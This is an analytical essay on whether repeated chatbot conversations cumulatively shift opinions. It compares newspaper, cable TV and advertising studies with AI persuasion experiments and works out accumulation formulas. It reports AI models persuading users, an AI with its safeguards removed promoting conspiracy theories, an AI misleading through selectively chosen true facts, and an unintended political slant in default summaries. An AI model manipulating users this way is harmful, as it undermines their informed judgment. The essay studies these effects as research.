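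Yousif and colleagues' participants gave a shared source nearly as much weight as independent ones, even when the articles named it. Chatbots often don't name the source of a claim, so the tenant would have even less information than those participants had. If three chatbots rely on the same housing study, she may take their answers for three separate opinions.

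## Long exposure to news and advertising

Participants in laboratory experiments usually hear a repeated claim without hearing it disputed. Newspaper readers, television viewers and voters hear opposing sides from different sources, often for years. Few of the political scientists who study these audiences ask them to rate how true a claim is. They mostly measure attitudes, turnout and votes, the later steps between belief and action that the trivia experiments do not measure.

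### Fox News viewers paid to watch CNN

In 2020 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, political scientists at Berkeley and Yale, paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American cable channel, to watch its more liberal rival CNN. They later published the experiment as *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. They told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN. According to *Columbia Journalism Review*, the roughly 800 people they recruited said they watched 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92 per cent called themselves Republicans.

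Broockman and Kalla let participants pick hours when they would be willing to watch CNN, then paid randomly chosen households $15 an hour to watch for four weeks, provided the viewers could answer questions about the programmes. The viewers got 12.4 out of 15 right on average, so most of them evidently did watch. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, the paid group had 304 people, who watched 5.8 hours a week, or about 23 hours in all.

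Three days after the payments stopped, the researchers surveyed both groups. The CNN viewers were 6 percentage points more likely than the others to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. Their rating of Donald Trump fell by 3 points on a "feeling thermometer", a standard survey scale of warmth towards a person. They did not change party, and Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how they voted in November, more than five weeks after the payments ended.

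Much of the change came from hearing about different events. Broockman and Kalla describe "partisan coverage filtering", in which a channel leaves out stories that would hurt its side. Fox gave little time to Trump's failures over Covid, and CNN gave little to the agreements he had helped arrange between Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A channel that does this is more like a chatbot that selects its arguments than one that repeats a sentence, so the illusory truth effect may not have played any part.

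The viewers also came to trust Fox less. They disagreed more than the control group (by 0.20 standard deviations) with the statement that Fox would discuss it if Trump did something bad. Their opinion of CNN stayed the same, so a month of watching changed some of their beliefs without any measurable growth in trust. Morrin and colleagues, by contrast, expect a chatbot's users to give its answers more weight as they grow used to it. However, these viewers started with a low opinion of CNN, and few chatbot users start with a low opinion of the chatbot.

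Broockman and Kalla surveyed people again several months later. Kalla told Yale Alumni Magazine that these later data are inconclusive, but that most viewers had returned to Fox and many of the effects appeared to have dissipated. The experiment cannot show whether any fading came from the passage of time or from hearing Fox's side again. Because the researchers surveyed the outcome only after the full four weeks, they also cannot tell whether the fourth week added as much as the first or almost nothing.

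### A newspaper that Merseyside stopped buying

Four weeks is short compared with the years people spend reading the same newspaper. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) include the cumulative effect of repeated exposure among the ways AI-made falsehoods could do harm, but they judged the potential for harm of 112 examples and did not follow an audience over time. Studying long-term effects is difficult, partly because readers choose their newspapers. If readers of a Eurosceptic paper dislike the European Union, the paper may have persuaded them, or they may have bought it because they already agreed.

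Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof used a boycott to get around this problem. After the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster, which led to the deaths of 97 Liverpool football supporters, *The Sun*, a popular tabloid, published false stories blaming the fans. Many people in Merseyside, the county around Liverpool, stopped buying it for good. Over the following decades, *The Sun* campaigned against the European Union, and people in Merseyside read far less of that campaign than people in the rest of England, for reasons unrelated to Europe.

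Foos and Bischof (*American Political Science Review*, 2022) compared survey answers in Merseyside with those elsewhere, before and after the boycott began. If hostility to the EU had risen by 10 points elsewhere and by 4 points in Merseyside (invented figures), they would attribute the 6-point gap to the boycott. Using surveys covering about three decades, they found that the boycott had made attitudes to the EU more favourable, mainly among working-class people who had given up *The Sun* and people who grew up during the boycott. The results of the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU were consistent with this finding.

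The method assumes that opinion in Merseyside would otherwise have moved in step with opinion elsewhere, which it might not have. The county received a great deal of European regional aid from the 1990s onwards, and this could have improved residents' views of the EU whatever they read. But there is no obvious reason the aid would have affected former *Sun* readers most, so the newspaper probably accounts for some of the difference.

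Of the studies here, this one gives the most support to the claim that small influences add up. Someone who buys a newspaper six days a week for ten years sees more than 3,000 issues. No single issue is likely to change her mind about Europe, but Foos and Bischof measured the effect of the newspaper's absence over the whole period. They could not say how much more effect ten years of reading has than two. The importance of people who grew up under the boycott suggests that whether someone ever starts reading the newspaper may matter a good deal.

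### Eight months of advertisements against Trump

Field experiments on political campaigns have mostly found very small effects on how people vote. A common objection is that the experiments exposed people to too little campaigning, and one American pollster compared them to testing the health effects of a single potato chip. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested much heavier exposure in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*.

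Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million on social media advertisements for Biden and against Trump in the eight months before the 2020 election. It aimed them at voters in five closely contested states who seemed persuadable and did not follow politics closely, and withheld them from a randomly chosen control group. Aggarwal and colleagues compared the official turnout records of 1.7 million people in the targeted group with those of 288,000 in the control group. The people whom Facebook matched to an account received an average of 754 advertisements each, about three a day.

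The campaign had no detectable effect on average turnout. It raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among people who leaned towards Trump, a difference of 0.7 points. Facebook matched only about 60 per cent of the targeted voters. If the campaign affected only the matched voters, the difference among them was about 1.2 points (0.7 ÷ 0.6), which is still very little for 754 advertisements.

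Even the 0.7-point estimate is less certain than the size of the experiment suggests. Its confidence interval runs from zero to 1.4 points, and the researchers decided to divide people by their support for Trump after seeing the early voting data, though before seeing the final turnout records. In a comment on the experiment, Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025) confirmed the estimates from the original data. They found larger effects, including on average turnout, when they used a machine-learning method that looks for differences between subgroups, and they attribute the discrepancy to the method.

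Because ballots are secret, Aggarwal and colleagues could not tell whether anyone switched candidates. Some Trump supporters may have stayed at home because they thought worse of him, or only because they lost enthusiasm. The researchers also did not ask people what they believed, so the advertisements may have changed beliefs, which turnout records do not measure.

Few people paid the advertisements much attention. Users clicked on about one in a hundred of the promoted news stories, and only 53 per cent of the videos played for at least two seconds while at least half visible. Seeing 754 advertisements therefore involves far less reading than getting 754 answers from a chatbot, or perhaps even 50.

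### The tenth advertisement for a product

Marketing researchers have long studied how many times to show an advertisement. Susanne Schmidt and Martin Eisend's 2015 meta-analysis of experiments, published in the *Journal of Advertising*, found that attitudes to the brand were most favourable after about ten exposures. People's memory of the advertisement improved steadily with each exposure, with no sign of levelling off before the eighth.

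This peak fits the inverted U that Koch described, but truth ratings in the text-message study were still rising after 15 messages. The same repetition can therefore affect beliefs and attitudes differently, and a curve fitted to truth ratings may overstate how long attitudes keep changing.

Schmidt and Eisend found that repetition improved attitudes more when people cared little about the product and when the exposures were spread out. The tenant's weekly conversations are spread out, but she has a stake in rent control because she pays rent. The results also come from experiments in which competitors seldom reply.

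### One partisan article or two

Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, tried to measure cumulative effects on attitudes directly. In the first of three experiments, Americans read a short article that either opposed legalising marijuana and was attributed to Fox News, supported it and was attributed to the liberal channel MSNBC, or was about grocery shopping. A week later they read another. The researchers could compare people who had read two articles from the same side with people who had read one.

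There was no reliable evidence that two articles had more effect than one, but the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference. Only 1,194 people were randomly assigned articles in both weeks, and they were spread over nine combinations. The confidence interval for the effect of two Fox articles ran from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one. Baum and colleagues calculated that a simpler design with three groups would need about 11,000 people to show that a second Fox article adds anything, even if it adds as much as the first. If it adds less, the number rises steeply.

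Earlier experiments had mixed results. Baum and colleagues cite one in which a second set of partisan editorials shifted people's views further, though by less than the first, and another in which repeated exposure had no more effect than a single exposure.

The other two experiments, on breaking up large technology companies, tested whether effects lasted. In one, people who watched an MSNBC clip wanted to break up 0.49 more companies than people who watched a cooking clip, and 0.23 more a week later, so 47 per cent of the effect remained. People who watched a Fox clip wanted to break up 0.31 fewer companies, and 0.11 fewer a week later, so 37 per cent remained, though the later difference was not statistically significant. In the experiment by Henderson and colleagues, about 40 per cent of the effect on truth ratings remained after a week. The similar percentages may be a coincidence, because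 in the experiment that used articles the MSNBC effect did not shrink and the Fox effect disappeared. Only 38 per cent of participants came back for the second survey in that experiment, and 54 per cent in the one with clips.

### When the other side answers

An opposing message can weaken accumulation by cancelling part of what the first source added, or by arriving after the earlier effect has faded. In experiments published in 2010, Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that people who received opposing messages at different times usually gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had decayed. But people who had thought carefully about the first message as they read it tended to stick with it.

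Suppose that every Monday a chatbot moves the tenant 4 points towards the builders' side, and every Thursday a leaflet from a tenants' union moves her 4 points back. Half of her current position fades between messages. After the first Monday she is 4 points towards the builders. By Thursday 2 of those points remain, and the leaflet takes her to 2 points on the tenants' side. The next Monday she is 3 points towards the builders. If this continues for a year, her opinion swings by about 2.7 points either way without building up in either direction. A survey could make either the chatbot or the union look influential, depending on whether it was taken on a Monday or a Thursday evening.

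*The Sun*'s readers could hear pro-European arguments too, but probably less often than American voters hear from both parties in an election year. *How Campaign Ads Stimulate Political Interest* describes a 2011 experiment by Gerber and colleagues in which television advertisements for one candidate for governor changed people's voting intentions, but the effect fell to zero within a week. Acronym's advertisements were a small part of what voters saw in 2020. *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising*, which leaves the study's conclusions unchanged, puts Acronym's share at 0.68 per cent of all spending on federal races on Facebook. The advertisements' effects on Biden's and Trump's supporters differed more in early voting than in voting on election day. This result was exploratory, but Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that the early advertisements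 may have reached people before competition intensified.

Earlier exposure complicates the comparison between the studies. By 2020 American voters had heard about Trump almost daily for five years, and the first thousand messages had probably already had whatever effect they could have on their opinions. An experiment that adds 754 messages measures only the effect of those additional messages, so it can find almost nothing even if the previous five years changed opinions a great deal. This may be part of the reason why decades without *The Sun* seem to have had a larger effect than Acronym's eight-month campaign.

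### Which of these a chatbot user resembles

The tenant's exposure resembles a newspaper reader's in length and regularity. She chose the source, she reads what it gives her, and she may keep the habit for years. Her reasons for choosing it may have had nothing to do with politics. Broockman and Kalla (2025) argue in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption* that viewers form habits for partisan channels because of their nonpolitical qualities, even when they do not fully share the channel's slant. A chatbot that is good at tax forms could likewise attract users who would never have chosen it for its views on housing.

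The comparison does not hold for content. *The Sun* campaigned openly and brought up Europe whether or not its readers had asked, while the tenant's chatbot has only a slight lean and discusses rent control only when she raises it. She can also ask it for the case against its own answer, which a newspaper reader cannot do. Chatbot users each get their own answers, whereas Merseyside's residents gave up the paper together, so some of the change there may have come from conversations among neighbours who had all stopped reading it.

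Unlike the paid CNN viewers, she has no opposing channel to return to, unless she has kept up her other sources of news. This may matter more than the number of conversations. If she reads the chatbot's answers alongside a local newspaper and the union's leaflets, her exposure resembles that of a voter in a contested state, and most of each small gain may be lost. If the chatbot replaces those sources, nobody contradicts it from week to week. A rent control measure in a single city also attracts much less advertising than a presidential election, so she would have to look harder for the other side.

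## Single AI conversations and the arithmetic of accumulation

Small shifts in the tenant's opinion can add up over a year only if a single conversation has a large enough effect and enough of that effect lasts until the next one. Researchers have measured the immediate effect many times, but they have measured how much of it lasts in only a few follow-up surveys, mostly after conversations in which they had told the chatbot which side to argue for.

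### The effect of one conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that averaged nine minutes, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved opinion by roughly 10 points, while reading a 200-word message written by the same models moved it by about 7.

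Opinions of presidential candidates were harder to change. In the summer of 2024, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, a study they reported in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, about six minutes with a pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters almost 4 points towards him on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump voters about 2.3 points towards her. A chatbot that supported the candidate people already preferred had little effect.

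The same team also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai report double-digit effects for that measure in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Most voters had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump. The tenant's rent control measure is more like the psychedelics measure, though she has more at stake in it than most people have in psychedelics.

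Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. The humans included ordinary survey workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters. The AI models moved people by about 13 points compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political. The debaters moved people by 9.7 points, even after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

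After talking with the AI, 48 per cent of those who had initially opposed the position supported it, crossing the middle of the scale. This partly addresses a concern one of *Nature*'s referees had about Lin and colleagues' experiment, that a fall from 100 to 98 in someone's support for a candidate may mean very little.

All of these figures come from paid participants. The conversations in the comparison with human experts lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would argue politics with a chatbot for that long unprompted. Nature Asia (2025) notes that Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether a real campaign would have the same effect.

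### What is left after one month and after ten

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again a month after the first of their 2025 experiments and found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect they measured remained after a month, or roughly one point out of 100.

The longest follow-up comes from the comparison with human experts. In September 2026, a median of 10 months after the policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people rated the same statements. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

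The surviving effect of 1.9 points is small. One objection to these experiments is that participants might shift their ratings only to please the researchers, but Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this would not easily explain an effect that lasts for months. They did not preregister the follow-up, and about three in ten of the original participants did not answer it. The AI's advantage over humans held when they checked for the effects of this dropout.

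The effect on behaviour did not last. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and a conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus and detected no effect of the earlier conversation.

### Effects that seemed not to fade

Some researchers report shifts that held or grew. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and four with one that talked about other things. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating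 fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average among the 26 people involved rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later.

The paper's abstract says the effect strengthened over two weeks, but only 47 people came back and neither of the later changes was statistically significant. The data are consistent with the effect having weakened or strengthened modestly. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above five and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, which could explain the shift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but the control scenarios started close to the middle and so had less room to drift.

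They also claim that subtle effects could lead to large cumulative changes, given how many people rely on chatbots. Their experiment had no second conversation about the same scenario, so it offers no evidence on that point. Participants' moral judgments shifted, but their views of how severely to punish the wrongdoer moved only a little on the day of the conversation, and overall that smaller shift had disappeared two weeks later.

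*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that an AI dialogue meant to make people readier to accept that they might be wrong retained 102 per cent of its effect after two weeks. With 400 participants, the uncertainty around that figure is wide enough to include a loss of about half the effect.

Evidence on whether the effects last is mixed. In a 2024 experiment, conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average, and Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* reports that the change persisted for two months. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI tutor corrected popular myths better than a textbook did at first, but lost much of its advantage within two months. In *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025),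 a thesis on kidney markets and free trade, most shifts lasted a week. By the seventh week only arguments told as stories still had an effect, though the researcher could still detect an overall change in the eighteenth.

The table sets out the results for which both an immediate and a later figure exist.

| Experiment | Outcome | At once | Later | Delay | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Agreement with a policy, 0 to 100 | about 10 | about 4 | 1 month | 36–42% |
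| *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* | Support for a candidate, 0 to 100 | 2 to 4 | about 1 | 1 month | about a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI | Agreement with a policy, 0 to 100 | 12.9 | 1.9 | 10 months (median) | 14% |
| The same, human persuaders | Agreement with a policy, 0 to 100 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 10 months (median) | 5% |
| Teng and colleagues, leniency | Immorality, 9-point scale | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2 weeks | no loss detected |

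Belief in a conspiracy theory is an outcome close to a truth rating, while support for a candidate or a policy is an attitude. People may hold on to a specific fact that undermined a conspiracy theory for longer than a slightly warmer feeling about a politician.

### A slant that nobody asked for

Unlike those chatbots, the tenant's has no instruction to persuade her, so the experiment on history summaries by Shu, Karell and colleagues is a better match. Its 1,912 participants read about a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968, then gave their opinions on related matters, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

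The default GPT-4o summaries produced a shift of 2.5 points out of 100, about a fifth of what the AI persuaders achieved. When Shu and colleagues told the model to frame the events in a liberal way, the shift was about 5 points, roughly twice the effect of the unintended slant in the default summaries. All the summaries were factually accurate.

The effect of the default summaries is near the limit of what the experiment could detect. When the researchers split readers into liberals, moderates and conservatives, they found no significant effect in any group. But they found that GPT-4o's default summaries leaned liberal across many similar events, which makes it more likely that a regular user would encounter the same lean again.

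Nobody knows how long a shift of this kind lasts, so any estimate for the tenant's year has to use a retention figure from conversations in which a chatbot argued hard for one side. The effects of those conversations could last longer because they contain far more argument to remember. But a reader who doesn't notice an argument has less reason to reconsider and reject it, which could make this kind of shift last longer instead.

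### Corrections that undo the effect

The tenant might also come across a rebuttal before the next conversation. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested an immediate rebuttal. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, which used GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1.

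The researchers then told the people whose belief the chatbot had strengthened that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted each of its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief also fell below its starting level after the correction.

One correction therefore more than cancelled the effect of one conversation, but under favourable conditions. The correction followed within minutes, addressed exactly the claims the person had read, and included an admission of deceit. Costello and colleagues did not survey people again later, so the correction's effect might fade before the belief does. The experiment also does not show whether one correction would cancel the effect of twenty conversations.

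Corrections can also only address false claims. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief by about 4.6 points on average, partly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. The tenant's chatbot might mislead her about rent control in the same way, and a fact-checker could find every sentence true.

People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, three of the four models raised belief by between 16 and 23 points when arguing for the theory, but the share of people willing to post in its favour rose by less than 9 percentage points, and none of these rises was statistically significant. (The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to argue for conspiracy theories and lowered belief in them.)

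### A formula for the total

The simplest model of accumulation assumes that every conversation adds the same amount of influence, E, and that a fixed share, r, of the accumulated influence lasts until the next conversation.

After the first conversation the total is E. By the second, rE is left, and the conversation brings the total to E + rE. After the third it is E + rE + r²E, and so on. This is a geometric series, and its sum after n conversations is:

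total = E × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Because r is less than 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero, and the total approaches a ceiling of E / (1 − r). At the ceiling, the loss between conversations equals the gain from the next one.

Suppose each conversation moves the tenant by 1 point and 40 per cent of any shift survives a month, close to the figure from 2025. If she consults the chatbot monthly, r is 0.4 and the ceiling is 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 points. If she consults it weekly, less fades between conversations, so r rises to 0.4^(7/30), or about 0.81, and the ceiling to about 5 points. With daily use, r is about 0.97 and the ceiling is about 33 points.

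By this formula, the total effect depends heavily on how often someone uses a chatbot and very little on how long they have been using it, because the total passes 90 per cent of its ceiling within three months at any frequency. Someone who has used a chatbot every week for three years would be hardly more affected than someone who started using one weekly last spring.

### Where the formula goes wrong

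Assuming that each conversation produces the same gain soon leads to impossible results. With the 12.9 points the AI persuaders achieved, the formula gives a ceiling of 67 points for weekly conversations and about 430 for daily ones, on a scale that ends at 100.

The ten-month survey does not fit the assumption that the effect fades at a constant rate. If 40 per cent survived each month, only about 0.01 per cent would remain after ten months. The AI persuaders' 12.9-point effect would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point, but the researchers measured 1.9 points. Leaving 14 per cent after ten months at a constant rate would require about 82 per cent to survive each month, twice the share found in the one-month surveys. That rate would also raise the weekly ceiling from 5 points to 22, so the estimate depends heavily on which follow-up survey is used.

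Changes in opinion seem to fade quickly at first and then slowly, as changes in truth ratings do. One way to model this is to split each conversation's effect into a part that fades and a part that stays. If 14 per cent of the effect is permanent and the rest shrinks to 30 per cent of its size each month, about 40 per cent is left after one month and 14 per cent after ten, which matches both surveys.

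This version has no ceiling because part of each conversation's effect is permanent. After a year of weekly conversations with an initial effect of 1 point each, the permanent parts add up to 52 × 0.14, or 7.3 points, and the fading parts add another 3.5. The total is about 11 points and would grow by a further 7 every year. With daily conversations, it would be 73 points after one year and well past 100 after two. The assumption that every conversation adds the same amount must therefore be wrong, at least for heavy users.

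The 14 per cent is uncertain as well. It comes from different models and participants than the one-month figures, and its interval runs from 3 to 26 per cent, which would put the weekly total between about 6 and 16 points. It is also an average, so one person in seven might have kept the whole shift while the others lost all of theirs. In that case, further conversations on the same subject might mostly persuade the same receptive people again, and the lasting part of the shift would stop growing.

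### When each conversation adds less

There is some direct evidence that gains shrink. In the comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues limited one set of AI conversations to replies of human length and speed. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation and did as well as the coached debaters, whose effect was 9.7 points. Without the limits, it made about 37 claims and moved people about 4 points further. So the first 12 claims added roughly 0.8 points each, and the next 25 added less than 0.2 each. The limits also changed message length and speed, and a reader may tire within a single chat in a way she would not over several weeks. But if people are persuaded mostly by new information, a second conversation that covers the same facts should add less than the first.

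Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users changed their beliefs less, in either direction, than people who rarely used AI. That fits the idea that each further conversation has less effect, although frequent users may differ in other ways. Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, and that trust in AI rose after the conversations, including those that promoted a conspiracy theory. This lends some support to Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues' idea that growing trust could make later answers more influential. The two tendencies may partly cancel out, and neither result comes from following people through repeated conversations.

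The cumulative effect depends on how the gains from each conversation shrink, as two simple rules show. Under the first, gains shrink with the number of conversations the tenant has had, following the logarithmic curve that fitted the text-message experiment on truth ratings. The first conversation adds 1 point, the second 0.58, the third 0.42 and the fifty-second about 0.03. Under the second, gains shrink as she moves further from her starting position. If the chatbot can move her by at most 10 points, a conversation adds 1 point at her starting position, half a point when she has moved 5, and nothing when she has moved 10.

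The table shows the total immediately after the last conversation of a year, if the first adds 1 point.

| Assumptions | Monthly use | Weekly use | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant fading, equal gains | 1.7 | 5.2 | 33 |
| Lasting part, equal gains | 2.9 | 10.8 | 73 |
| Lasting part, gains shrink as she approaches a 10-point limit | 2.5 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| Lasting part, gains shrink with each conversation | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

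In the last row, a year of weekly conversations leaves the tenant slightly less affected than she was right after the first. Her total peaks at about 1.5 points in the fourth week and then declines, because the later conversations add less than she loses between them. These estimates are probably too low, because the truth ratings behind the curve already include some fading and the calculation therefore counts part of the loss twice. A chatbot that makes a new argument each time would also lose its effect more slowly than one that repeats a sentence.

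The last two rows differ on whether a remembered argument can persuade again. Suppose the tenant's opinion has drifted back to where it began, but she still remembers the argument about landlords leaving the market. If the argument persuades her only while it is new, hearing it again will do little, as in the last row. If it persuades her again because her opinion has drifted back, the second-to-last row is closer to the truth.

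For the unintended slant in the history summaries, the first conversation would shift opinion by 2.5 points instead of 1. Multiplying the weekly column by 2.5 gives a total of about 2 to 27 points out of 100. A 27-point shift would turn a mild supporter of rent control into a mild opponent.

### Whether small effects matter because they add up

Psychologists have argued about this kind of reasoning for forty years. In 1985 the Yale psychologist Robert Abelson calculated that skill explains about a third of one per cent of the variance in whether a baseball player gets a hit in a single turn at bat. He used typical figures, an average success rate of 27 per cent and a standard deviation between players of 2.5 percentage points. Yet skill matters over a season, because in 500 turns at bat a player one standard deviation above average gets 12 or 13 more hits than an average one.

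David Funder and Daniel Ozer built on this example in 2019. They proposed treating a correlation of 0.05 as very small for explaining single events but potentially important in the not very long run, and one of 0.10 as small but potentially more consequential. The default history summaries had an effect of d = 0.14, or a correlation of about 0.07, so by this standard the effect on a regular chatbot user could well be important.

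Farid Anvari and colleagues answered this line of argument in 2023. They accept that small effects sometimes accumulate, but object to calling any small effect important because it might. Other processes can work against accumulation, for example when people get used to an influence or an opposing one cancels it. Anvari and colleagues ask anyone who claims that an effect matters to say which of these processes apply and to give reasons that others can check.

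Baseball satisfies both assumptions of the simple formula, with no fading at all. A player's skill helps him about as much at his five-hundredth turn at bat as at his first, and his hits stay on his record. Shifts in opinion, however, shrink by more than half in a month, and later conversations probably add less than earlier ones. Abelson's argument shows that an effect can be tiny on one occasion and large over many, but not that chatbot influence is such a case. Anvari and colleagues have the stronger argument here, because plausible assumptions about fading and shrinking gains change the weekly total by a factor of more than ten.

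Funder and Ozer's broader point, that a small effect can be important, holds in two situations even without accumulation within one person. One is a small shift across very many people, and the other is a conversation just before a decision. If the tenant asks her chatbot about the rent control measure on the morning of the vote, the effect of its answer has almost no time to fade, and she may not ask again before she votes.

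We don't know how much the tenth or fiftieth conversation added to the effect on the woman who had a year of them. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effects they measured. To find out, researchers have to bring the same people back to the same subject several times and measure their opinions before and after each conversation.

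## Repeated AI sessions in controlled experiments

The experiment that most closely matches the tenant's year is Talk2AI, in which 770 Italian adults discussed the same subject with the same chatbot for four consecutive weeks. Other researchers have repeated sessions for up to a month, mostly to study attachment to a chatbot rather than opinions about the world. The experiments also differ in whether a claim, a subject or only the source repeats.

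### Four weekly conversations on one subject

Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues collected the conversations for *Talk2AI* (2026) in spring 2025. They randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or a Mistral model, and gave each person one topic: climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. In each session, participants wrote at least 50 words about their position, then exchanged ten messages with the model, whose replies were about 100 words each. Over four weeks, each participant read roughly 4,000 words of AI text on their topic.

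In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) asked participants after each conversation to rate from 1 to 100 how strong their initial arguments still were (their "conviction") and how far the conversation had changed their views. They report that conviction stayed close to where it began, and that people who started out highly convinced rarely became less so. Participants' ratings of how far their views had changed varied more.

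This is evidence against the idea that weekly conversations steadily weaken an opinion, but the design could have missed a large effect of the first conversation. Participants did not rate their conviction before the first conversation, so the ratings show only what the second, third and fourth added. If the first conversation moved someone by five points and the others had no effect, that person's ratings would not change.

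Slow growth would also have been hard to detect. Suppose each conversation adds 1 point and 81 per cent of the total survives each week, as in the simple formula for weekly use. The total would then rise by only 2 points, from 1 after the first conversation to 3 after the fourth. Carrillo and colleagues' evidence for stability is that people tended to stay in the same one of five bands, such as 60 to 90. Someone whose conviction slipped from 85 to 76 would have stayed in that band. Ratings also typically moved by about ten points from one week to the next, which would hide a small trend in any one person, though not in an average across 770 people.

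Every participant talked with an AI, so the experiment had no control group to show the effect of four weeks of news and repeated questioning alone. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four conversations, and Carrillo and colleagues kept 770 of them, or 29 per cent of those registered, after checking the data. People may have left early because the AI irritated them, or because they had changed their minds and lost interest.

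Asking participants whether they changed their minds is a poor substitute for measuring the change, because they may report one out of politeness or deny one out of pride. Carrillo and colleagues themselves suggest reading these answers as a sense of having been influenced. Their title claims that AI persuades only susceptible people, based largely on the finding that trust in AI was among the strongest predictors of reported change. But people who trust AI may just be more willing to credit it with changing their minds.

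The set-up also encouraged resistance. The platform offered participants ready-made challenges to the model, such as asking whether it was sure, and added a hidden instruction to their first message telling the model to point out fallacies in their arguments. As a result, the model criticised whatever each participant had written that week rather than arguing for the same conclusion with everyone. Talk2AI repeated a source and a subject with fresh arguments, but did not repeat any particular claim, so it provides little evidence about the illusory truth effect.

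### A persuader that people learned to doubt

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers paid 888 people for correct answers to a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. About a fifth took the quiz alone. The others chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for winning them over. For each question, the researchers chose at random whether the persuader should argue for the right or wrong answer.

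In 67.5 per cent of cases, quiz takers gave the answer that Claude argued for, compared with 59.9 per cent for human persuaders. Claude's lead was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about 1 point with each further question, leaving about 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders did as well at the end as at the beginning. In a second experiment, DeepSeek V3 started about 7 points above the human level and lost about 0.8 points per question.

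Most of the decline came when the AI argued for the wrong answer. In those cases, Claude's success rate fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question. When it argued for the right answer, the rate fell by less than half a point per question, which could be chance. A linear fit puts Claude's success rate with wrong answers at about 53 per cent on the first question and 39 per cent on the tenth. The human persuaders averaged 35 per cent.

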